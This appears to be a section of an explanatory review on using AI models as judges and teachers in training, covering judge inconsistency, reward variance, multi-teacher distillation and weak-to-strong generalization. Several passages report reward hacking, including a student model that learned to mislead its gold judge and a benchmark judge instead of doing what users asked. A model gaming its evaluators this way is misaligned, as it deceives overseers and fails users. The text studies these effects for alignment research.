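Asking a judge again doesn't help if its verdict depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as which answer comes first. Norman and colleagues had 16 judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the median judge's verdict in 9% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, and in 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench.

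A teacher's preference between two answers can also depend on the form of the question. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges often prefer one answer in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score when they rate the two separately. Developers use both methods to produce rewards, so the choice between them could change which answer the student learns to give.

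In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently six AI judges decide whether answers are safe. They collected 300 answers to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and 56 answers to requests about violence and other obvious harms. They translated all the answers into five languages, had a model paraphrase each piece of advice in ten ways, and asked the judges to assess every version. Across the paraphrases, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's matched 85% of the time. Gemini called one English answer safe although it contained no warnings, then called the Hindi translation unsafe because it contained no warnings.

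The other judges were more consistent, but consistency isn't always a good sign. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts on the advice matched across languages 100% of the time because it gave every answer the same verdict. It had also written the answers. A student can't learn from such verdicts which advice is dangerous.

### Saying one thing and doing another

A teacher's reasons can contradict its verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found cases in which Gemini described a safety problem in its comments on helpfulness or warnings but still labelled the answer safe. A student trained only on the labels never sees the comments, but it receives conflicting signals if the developer also uses the comments as criticism.

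*Constitutional AI* showed that a teacher can also write better answers than it gives by default and still teach well. But if some of the teacher's default behaviour gets into the training data, even a few contrary examples can override what the student has been taught, as they did in the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues.

### The same principles, different verdicts

Consistent teachers can still disagree if their written principles conflict or are vague. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that whoever ranks the answers must then decide which principle takes priority, so the ranking reflects that decision as well as the written text.

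For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising the board that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. On more than 70,000 of the requests, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

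Five of the twelve were OpenAI models, which the company trains to follow a published specification. Three judges from different companies checked their answers against it and decided by majority vote. The table counts unclear cases as failures:

| | Random requests | Requests on which the five models differed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
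| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Some of the rise in the middle row is unsurprising, since a wider range of answers is more likely to include a bad one. The bottom row is better evidence of a fault in the specification. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. For example, under the specification, models should assume good intentions but also avoid giving out dangerous information, and these can conflict when someone asks for risky research material. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

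The judges also disagreed about what the specification required. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. In one request, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted an answer that omitted both, because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected the same answer, reasoning that leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate. Students trained by these two judges would learn different rules, although both judges had read the same specification.

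AI judges disagree about some principles far more than others. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude into requirements and asked five models whether answers in real conversations met them. For 20 of the principles, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations. For two, including a requirement to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%. The original principles told a judge which of two answers to prefer, so rewriting them as requirements for a single answer may have made them harder to apply. On the five most disputed principles, disagreement generally fell when the researchers told every judge to interpret the principle in the same way, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose.

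Some of the apparent disagreement between models comes from individual models being inconsistent. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), Clifford, Amir and colleagues gave several models the same principles and asked which of two answers each principle favoured. Different models agreed about 73% of the time, but a single model agreed with its own earlier verdict only about 81% of the time. Using a single model would therefore reduce disagreement only from about 27% to about 19%.

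Combining the principles adds another source of disagreement. When Clifford and colleagues took the majority verdict across individual principles, it matched a model's overall judgement only 73% of the time. This rose to 78% after they filtered the principles and rewrote some using cases where those principles had failed.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to separate indecision from disagreement. Let $x_k$ be the probability that judge $k$ considers an answer permitted under a rule, $\bar x$ the average over $\ell$ judges, and $s^2$ the variance between them. The rule's ambiguity in that case is

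$$4\bar x(1-\bar x)=\frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}x_k(1-x_k)+4s^2$$

Suppose the rule is "Do not give medical advice", and the answer tells a user not to double a dose of blood-pressure tablets. Two judges are sure that the rule permits this answer, and two are undecided, giving a probability of 0.5 that it does. The ambiguity is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, of which 0.5 comes from indecision and 0.25 from disagreement between judges. Separating the two is useful because they have different remedies. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work with human judges in which extra context reduced indecision and discussion reduced disagreement.

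They also found that a model's opinion of whether a rule sounds clear predicts agreement poorly. On rules they had worded to mislead, direct ratings didn't separate those that produced agreement from those that didn't, but trying the rules on specific cases did. A developer could try a constitution on specific cases in the same way before training on it.

### Several teachers for one student

Jin, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, tested whether several teachers would correct one another's mistakes on multiple-choice questions about common sense and biomedicine. Students trained on the correct answers together with the teachers' explanations. The table shows the students' average accuracy. In the last column, a small model chose one of four teachers for each question, and the student saw only that teacher's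 explanation.

| Student's parameters | No teacher | One teacher | Two | Three | Four | One chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 43.5 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| 248 million | 53.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 56.6 |
| 783 million | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 67.2 |

When students saw every explanation, they did better with two teachers than with one, but adding more teachers lost most of that gain. Only the middle-sized student did worse with four teachers than with one, and by less than a point. The paper also gives a second figure, 42.4, for the smallest student with four teachers, so small differences here mean little.

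The researchers blame conflicts between the teachers' explanations. Differences in quality may also be a cause, because two of the four teachers scored only about 50% themselves. But quality doesn't fully explain the results either, since the second teacher was one of the weak ones and helped, while the fourth was the strongest and made little difference.

Choosing one explanation per question helped every student. This supports the idea that conflicting explanations do harm. However, the small model that made the choices had also learned which teacher tended to be right, so the students probably got better explanations too. Using GPT-4 to merge all four explanations into one helped much less, with scores of 42.0, 53.4 and 63.3.

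The known answers to these questions could correct a confused student. Questions of conduct often have no known answer, and different teachers may not share a standard. In English, the judges in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study matched one another on the safety of risky advice 74% of the time, but two judges that each called 90% of answers safe at random would match 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.04, no better than chance. For violence and other obvious harms it was 0.60. The judges differed partly on principle, as Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all.

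If a developer mixes labels from teachers that disagree, the student gets labels that are close to random on the contested requests. Taking a majority vote gives it a clearer target, but the vote is more accurate than a single teacher only if the teachers make different mistakes. Three teachers that are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, produce a wrong majority about 10% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same requests, such as those about medicines, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

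### Consistently wrong

The most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested was Qwen 3 8B, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias. Its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that a preference for the first answer can remain when a developer averages many verdicts. Having the judge compare each pair in both orders exposes this bias, but only because the developer already knows that order shouldn't matter. There is no equally simple test for whether a judge has a mistaken belief about medicines.

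Other comparisons show that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily a better one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave the same score again 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B did so 92.3% of the time, yet Qwen's scores were closer to people's. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. For Hausa, it assigned the same categories 91% of the time when it repeated the task, but its agreement with human annotations was only 0.08 out of 1 by the strictest measure. Some of that gap reflects differences between the annotators, who agreed with one another less than the judge agreed with itself.

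A consistent teacher's mistakes at least form a pattern that a developer can find and correct. A person who checked 20 random labels from either of the two invented teachers would expect to find about four mistakes, so the teachers would look equally good. Sorting the mistakes by kind of request would show that all of the consistent teacher's mistakes were about medicines.

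## What makes a model a good judge of another model's answers?

A good judge ranks the student's likely answers correctly and gives them clearly different scores. If the scores are almost equal, the student learns slowly even when the ranking is correct. Accuracy becomes more important as training continues, because the student finds answers that the judge overrates. The best judge therefore depends on the student and on how long the student will train. Most of the experiments measure general answer quality, though a few measure harmlessness.

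Here, a judge is a teacher that only scores or compares answers. It may be a reward model or an ordinary language model instructed to rate them.

### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually choose a judge by its ranking accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that the distance between the scores matters too. They measure it with reward variance:

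$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the student's policy, and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the student's answers. Because the average is weighted by how often the student gives each answer, the same judge's scores can have high variance for one student and low variance for another.

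Suppose a student has four possible answers to the question about the missed blood-pressure tablet, and two judges score them:

| Answer | Student's probability | True rank | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Says that it depends on the tablet | 0.500 | Third | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Advises against doubling the dose | 0.300 | Second | 0.51 | 1 |
| 3. Advises against doubling and explains the next dose | 0.199 | Best | 0.52 | 0.8 |
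| 4. Says to take both | 0.001 | Worst | −1 | −1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | | 0.002 | 0.22 |

Judge A ranks all four answers correctly, but it gives nearly the same score to the three that the student usually gives. Nearly all of the variance in its scores comes from the fourth answer, which the student gives once in a thousand times.

To see what this does to training, take the simplest case, in which each answer has its own adjustable raw score inside the student. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the push on an answer's raw score is then

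$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

Judge A's average is about 0.505, so its push towards the third answer, which is the best one, is 0.199 × 0.015, or about 0.003. Judge B's average is about 0.458 and its push is 0.068, more than 20 times as strong. The student therefore learns the third answer faster under Judge B at first, even though Judge B wrongly scores the second answer higher. If training continues, the average under Judge B eventually passes 0.8 and the push on the third answer turns negative. The student then settles on the second answer, whereas Judge A would slowly lead it to the third.

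### Why low variance slows learning

If the student's likely answers all have nearly the same score, moving probability from one to another hardly changes the average score. Researchers call this a flat landscape because, if the average score is pictured as height, training has almost no slope to follow.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the student's average reward by a given amount is at least

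$$t\ \ge\ C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the student before training. The number $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the answers, the network and any penalty for moving away from the original student. It doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the judge's own scores.

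The proof also shows that the slope can't change quickly when the variance is low, so a flat start can't soon become steep. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so it doesn't guarantee that a high variance will make learning fast. However, *MMR1* (2025) shows that in a basic form of reinforcement learning, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance.

Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it probably wouldn't help much. Training estimates the slope from a few sampled answers, and larger scores magnify the errors in that estimate along with the slope. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results.

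Low variance in scores is a particular problem when training conduct, because serious misbehaviour is often rare. Suppose a judge gives 1 to a safe answer and 0 to an unsafe one. The variance is 0.25 for a student that is safe half the time, but only 0.01 for one that is safe 99% of the time. If training compares eight answers to each prompt, the second student's answers will all be safe 92% of the time, and it will learn nothing from those comparisons because the scores are identical. A developer would need prompts on which the student misbehaves more often. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) uses a similar approach, adapting prompts to the student so that the judge can distinguish between its answers.

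### A perfect ranking that taught slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of people's true preferences. The student was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained five judges on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, which the student had written, and off-policy pairs from a public dataset. They made a sixth judge by dividing the true scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserved every ranking but reduced the variance.

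| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the student's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, reduced scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The student's true reward rose much more slowly with the perfect ranking than with less accurate judges. Early in training, an imperfect judge worked better than the true reward. Across the six judges, the student's improvement in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with the judge's accuracy on the student's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

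The result rests on only six judges, one of them artificial. When the researchers repeated the test with a smaller student and various other changes, the correlation for variance alone fell to between 0.26 and 0.41. The correlation for the combined measure ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, and was lowest when the five trained judges had similar variances, which left little for variance to explain. The training method may also matter. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, divides each group of scores by that group's own spread, which would largely undo the reduction in spread that made the sixth judge slow. The main experiment used RLOO, which does not do this.

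The two accuracy columns matter to anyone choosing a judge from a public ranking, because such rankings usually test judges on answers from other models, as in the last column. Of the five trained judges, the one that had seen none of the student's answers did best on that test and worst on the student's own answers. Judges that did well on other models' answers but badly on the student's were poor teachers, and their students tended to learn to exploit them. A developer can check for this problem by having people rank pairs of the student's answers and comparing their rankings with the judge's.

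### The best judge depends on the student

Razin and colleagues also trained six students with four publicly available reward models. The first row of the table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used test of ranking accuracy. The other rows give each student's gain in true reward. "Instruct" marks students that the Llama models' developer had already trained to follow instructions.

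| Student | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's benchmark score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
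| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The judge with the highest benchmark score was best for four of the six students. The clearest exception was Llama-3.2-1B, which learned most from a judge that scored 16 points lower. Some of the differences between judges are within the margin of error, including the one between the two best judges for Pythia-1B.

RM-Gemma-2B shows why high variance alone isn't enough. It had the highest variance for every student, and each student's score rose more with this judge than with any other. But it was also the least accurate on the students' answers, and four of the six students made their smallest gain in true reward with it. Pythia-1B's score from this judge rose by 0.47, while its true reward rose by only 0.11.

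Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) recommend in *RewardBench 2* that the judge be built from the same line of models as the student. They found that when it isn't, results after reinforcement learning can be much worse, even if the judge scores well on their benchmark. The benchmark better predicted how well a judge picks the best of several finished answers, a method called best-of-N sampling that leaves the student's weights unchanged. This fits a proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N.

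Malik and colleagues also test whether a judge's scores vary for good reasons. If a model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally right. A good judge's scores should differ more between right and wrong answers than among right answers. Otherwise, some of the variation in its scores comes from arbitrary preferences, which the student will also learn.

### When the student exploits the judge

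Razin and colleagues found that with an imperfect judge, the student's true reward stops rising sooner and may eventually fall. This is reward hacking, in which the student raises its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. An accurate judge delays reward hacking and leads the student to a given level of true reward with less change from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence, which could help preserve the student's existing good conduct.

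A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may still be unreliable during training, because training changes the answers it scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the judge has to remain reliable on whichever answers training leads the other model to produce.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how little such a test can reveal. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold" judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained students with the smaller judges and had the gold judge evaluate the results. The table compares four of the judges, with agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect:

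| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's view of the students by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on the gold scores | 85.1 | Poor |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very good |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very good |

The second and third judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but their students turned out very differently. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed students' exploitation of them but didn't prevent it. Longer reasoning helped, with students exploiting an 8B judge more severely when it had learned to reason in about 40 tokens than when it used about 200.

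When the researchers read about 100 answers from a student of the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to get very good results by misleading the gold judge instead of doing what users asked. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn it about this behaviour didn't solve the problem. The student also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, and won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons there against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The student had only eight billion parameters and had never trained against the gold judge or GPT-4.1.

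This is a failure of conduct as well as skill, and a developer who relied on the gold judge for the final evaluation would have missed it. A second AI judge might have missed it too, so people need to read some of the student's answers.

### Which of a judge's mistakes matter

Ranking accuracy counts all of a judge's mistakes equally, but some affect the student more than others. Shang and colleagues show that a wrong score has almost no effect if the student hardly ever gives the answer. A wrong score is also usually harmless if it is below the student's average score, unless the answer was actually the best one. The dangerous mistakes are high scores for bad answers that the student is reasonably likely to give.

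Some of a judge's mistakes can even help the student learn. A student may get stuck on a mediocre answer because it gives that answer often and earns a fair score for it. Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time, and that a judge that underrates the mediocre answer can speed learning up. For the same reason, they warn against giving partial credit when the student is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

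That advice could be risky for conduct. Suppose 60% of a student's answers dangerously tell users to take both tablets, 39% are safe but vague, and 1% are complete, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. By the formula above, the push towards the vague answer is 18 times as strong as the push towards the complete one. If the judge scores the vague answer 0, only the complete answer becomes more likely. But the push away from the dangerous answer becomes about 1/24 as strong, because that answer is no longer much worse than the average. A developer might prefer a student that soon becomes safe but vague to one that stays dangerous for longer on its way to the best answer.

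Shang and colleagues also designed versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted the student's results better than ordinary accuracy did, across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Getting clearer scores from the same judge

A developer can change how well a judge separates answers by changing only the format of its scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. The judges gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Ratings produced fewer ties between a student's answers in all eight settings tested.

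With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet they produced better students in seven of eight comparisons. The gains were small, the largest being a rise from 0.557 to 0.589 on a test of research questions. With a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. These experiments used GRPO, which rescales the scores during training. They suggest that a judge still needs to separate answers under this kind of training, because rescaling can enlarge a small difference but can't create one between tied answers.

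Asking the judge to score all the criteria in one request saves computing power, but it produced more groups of answers with identical scores, and students did better with it in only six of 16 comparisons. Combining the scores into one total can also hide differences, because an answer that does well on one criterion and badly on another ends up in the middle. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), the variance was 0.10 for the combined score and 0.18 for completeness alone.

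Zhang and colleagues usually got the best students when the judge gave its verdict before explaining it. They suggest that when a weak judge explains first, a faulty explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' experiments, where reasoning helped, but those judges had been trained specifically to reason about scores.

### Preference labels from AI judges

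Judges can also supply the preferences that train a reward model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues trained a student for harmlessness using preferences from a much larger judge, and it became more harmless than a student trained on human preferences. They also tried a judge the same size as the student on a summarising task. People preferred the resulting student's summaries to the original's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the judge was larger.

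Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned what such gains show. At the time, students commonly learned first from GPT-3.5's answers and then from the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage often raised their win rate by more than ten percentage points. But students trained only on GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The evaluation favoured the preference method, since GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the final answers.

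Sharma and colleagues suggest that a judge can only choose among the answers it is given. If none of the student's answers is very good, the student may learn more from copying a stronger model than from being told which answer is least bad. However, their results concern following instructions, not conduct.

The critique can't explain every gain from AI feedback. For helpful conversation, Lee and colleagues used the same model as judge and student, and the judge rated each answer directly. People preferred the trained student to the original model 66% of the time, and no stronger model was involved in that stage. Specialised training can also make up for a judge's small size. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) describes cases where a 125-million-parameter judge trained for the task gave a student more useful preferences than GPT-4 did with instructions alone.

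The order of a reward model's training pairs can affect how harmless the student becomes. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a 70B judge labelled pairs of summaries less accurately when people also found them hard to compare. They therefore trained the reward model first on easy pairs, made by asking a model for one good answer and one bad one, and gradually moved to pairs of ordinary answers. With Gemma 2B as the student, the trained version's answers beat the original's on harmlessness 92% of the time, compared with 83% for the conventional method. Sorting ordinary pairs from easy to hard achieved 90%, so most of the gain probably came from the order. GPT-4o judged harmlessness, and Liu and colleagues' results are a reason to confirm such gains with human readers.

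## Can a weaker model teach a stronger one?

A weaker model can teach a stronger one if the stronger model already knows most of what the task requires. The student can even outperform its teacher, because it doesn't copy all of the teacher's mistakes. How good it becomes depends on which mistakes it copies, so the most accurate of several weak teachers isn't always the best choice. Most of the evidence is about skill. The few experiments on conduct mainly test whether a student can recognise good behaviour, not whether it behaves well.

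Whether a weak model can teach aligned behaviour to a stronger one matters because people may come to know less than the models they oversee. An overseer who can't follow a million lines of code can't reliably judge whether the code is safe to run. Training a model on that person's judgements would be weak-to-strong training, with the person as the weak teacher.

### A small model's labels for GPT-4

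Burns and colleagues studied this problem at OpenAI in 2023 by using a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code can probably also detect whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the teacher would only have to draw out an ability the stronger model already has.

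On 22 language tasks, some of them about ethics, a GPT-4 student trained by a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's score and the student's own ceiling. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover over 40% with teachers closer to their own size. The test most relevant to a model's conduct was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is what a reward model does. On that test, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

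The students had learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy on the preference task often rose at first, then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues discouraged copying by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. They also passed labels up through models of intermediate size, which helped with chess but not with preferences.

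The experiment may make human oversight look easier than it will be. A future model will have learned a lot about how people judge things, so it could copy an overseer's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copies those of a small model. GPT-4's training data also included many examples of people doing these tasks well, but there may be no such examples for tasks beyond human ability.

### Why disagreement can be a good sign

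Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can outperform a teacher when it sees only the teacher's labels. Let $f^*$ be the correct answers, $f_w$ the weak teacher's answers and $f_s$ the student's answers after training. They prove that, under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_s-f^*)^2\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[(f_w-f^*)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(f_s-f_w)^2\big]$$

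The last term, called the misfit, is the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after training. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 9, the student's error is at most 1. In the simplest case, where the student is a linear model, the student's error equals the teacher's error minus the misfit.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. All the sets of answers that the student could learn to give can be pictured as a flat surface, with the correct answers somewhere on it. The teacher's answers are a point above the surface, and training moves the student to the point directly below. The teacher, the student and the correct answers form a right-angled triangle. The longest side is the teacher's distance from the correct answers, so its square is the sum of the squares of the other two sides. The vertical side is the part of the teacher's error that the student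 can't copy.

For this to work, the student must be able to represent the correct answers and find the closest match to the teacher's labels. The set of answers it could learn must also be convex, meaning that a blend of any two answers in the set is also in the set. Charikar and colleagues tested the result on predictions of molecular properties, where these conditions hold only approximately, and the student's improvement still closely followed the misfit.

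Disagreement isn't always good, though. When the researchers had the more capable model teach the less capable one, the misfit measured how much worse the student was than its teacher. A developer who sees that a student disagrees with its teacher therefore needs some other reason to believe the student is right.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the losses that developers use for classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirements for a convex set and for a student that can represent the correct answers. It adds a leftover error to the right-hand side, and the student is guaranteed to beat its teacher on average only if this error is smaller than the misfit.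 The error disappears when the student matches the average of the teachers that could have produced that student, which suggests training on the combined labels of several teachers.

The teacher's quality still limits the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that a weak teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated on new examples, and that the student shouldn't train for too long on the teacher's labels.

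### How the less accurate teacher can be better

If a student copies only some of its teacher's errors, a developer choosing between teachers needs to know which errors those are. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a linear student. Let $e$ be the teacher's errors, and let $P$ keep only the part of any set of answers that the student can represent. Then

$$\text{student's error}=\lVert f^*-Pf^*\rVert^2+\lVert Pe\rVert^2$$

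The first term is the error the student would still have if it had trained on correct labels. The second is the part of the teacher's error that the student copies. The teacher's own error is $\lVert e\rVert^2$, which also includes the part that the student can't represent.

As an invented example, suppose two teachers rate how risky it is to answer questions about medicines. The correct rating gives a weight of 5 to the size of the dose and ignores typing errors. Both teachers overrate the importance of the dose and also treat typing errors as a sign of risk. The student's internal features include the dose but not typing errors, so it can learn only the first weight. If the two features are unrelated and measured on the same standard scale, the squared errors are:

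| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on dose (correct: 5) | 6 | 7 |
| Weight on typing errors (correct: 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Errors in the two weights | 1 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
| Teacher's squared error | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Student's squared error | 1 | 4 |
| Misfit between student and teacher | 9 | 1 |

Teacher B is twice as accurate as teacher A by this measure, but its student's error is four times as large as that of A's student. This is because most of A's error comes from typos, which its student can't learn, while most of B's comes from the dose, and its student copies all of that error.

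Mixing the two teachers' labels wouldn't solve the problem if the developer chose the mix for its accuracy. In this example, adding any share of A's ratings to B's makes the labels less accurate, so the developer would use B alone and get the worse student. Li and Cai prove that choosing weights to make the combined labels as accurate as possible can make the student's error arbitrarily many times larger than it would be with the best weights, excluding the error that no teacher could remove.

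### What unlabelled data can't show

Without correct answers, a developer may be unable to tell which teacher is better, even after studying how the teachers and students answer a very large number of questions. Suppose the correct weight on dose were 8 instead of 5. The teachers and their students would give exactly the same ratings as before, but A's student would now be 2 away from the correct weight and B's student only 1 away. Their squared errors would be 4 and 1, so B would be the better teacher.

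The misfits would still be 9 and 1, so we can't use them to choose the teacher either. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the teacher with the smallest difference between its error and its misfit. That rule picks the right teacher in both versions of the example, and it picked the best of eight teachers in one of their tests on molecules. But we need correct answers to work out a teacher's error.

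A developer may not need many correct labels. In the example, the only missing fact is the correct weight on dose. Li and Cai show that with $m$ teachers, at most $m-1$ numbers are missing, however many features the student has. The expected error from misjudging those numbers falls in proportion to the number of correct labels. For conduct, these labels could come from careful human verdicts on a sample of cases, so the method helps only where people can still judge some cases reliably.

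The proof assumes squared error and a student that learns from every teacher through the same fixed linear rule. Training only a final layer on top of unchanged features can meet this condition, but ordinary training of all a language model's weights doesn't. Li and Cai tested the theory only on synthetic data. In one set of invented teachers, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. It is still an open question how often real teachers' errors have this kind of structure.

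### Models that make different mistakes

Experiments with real language models also suggest that accuracy isn't enough. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), allows for the fact that accurate models tend to agree anyway:

$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

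Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two.

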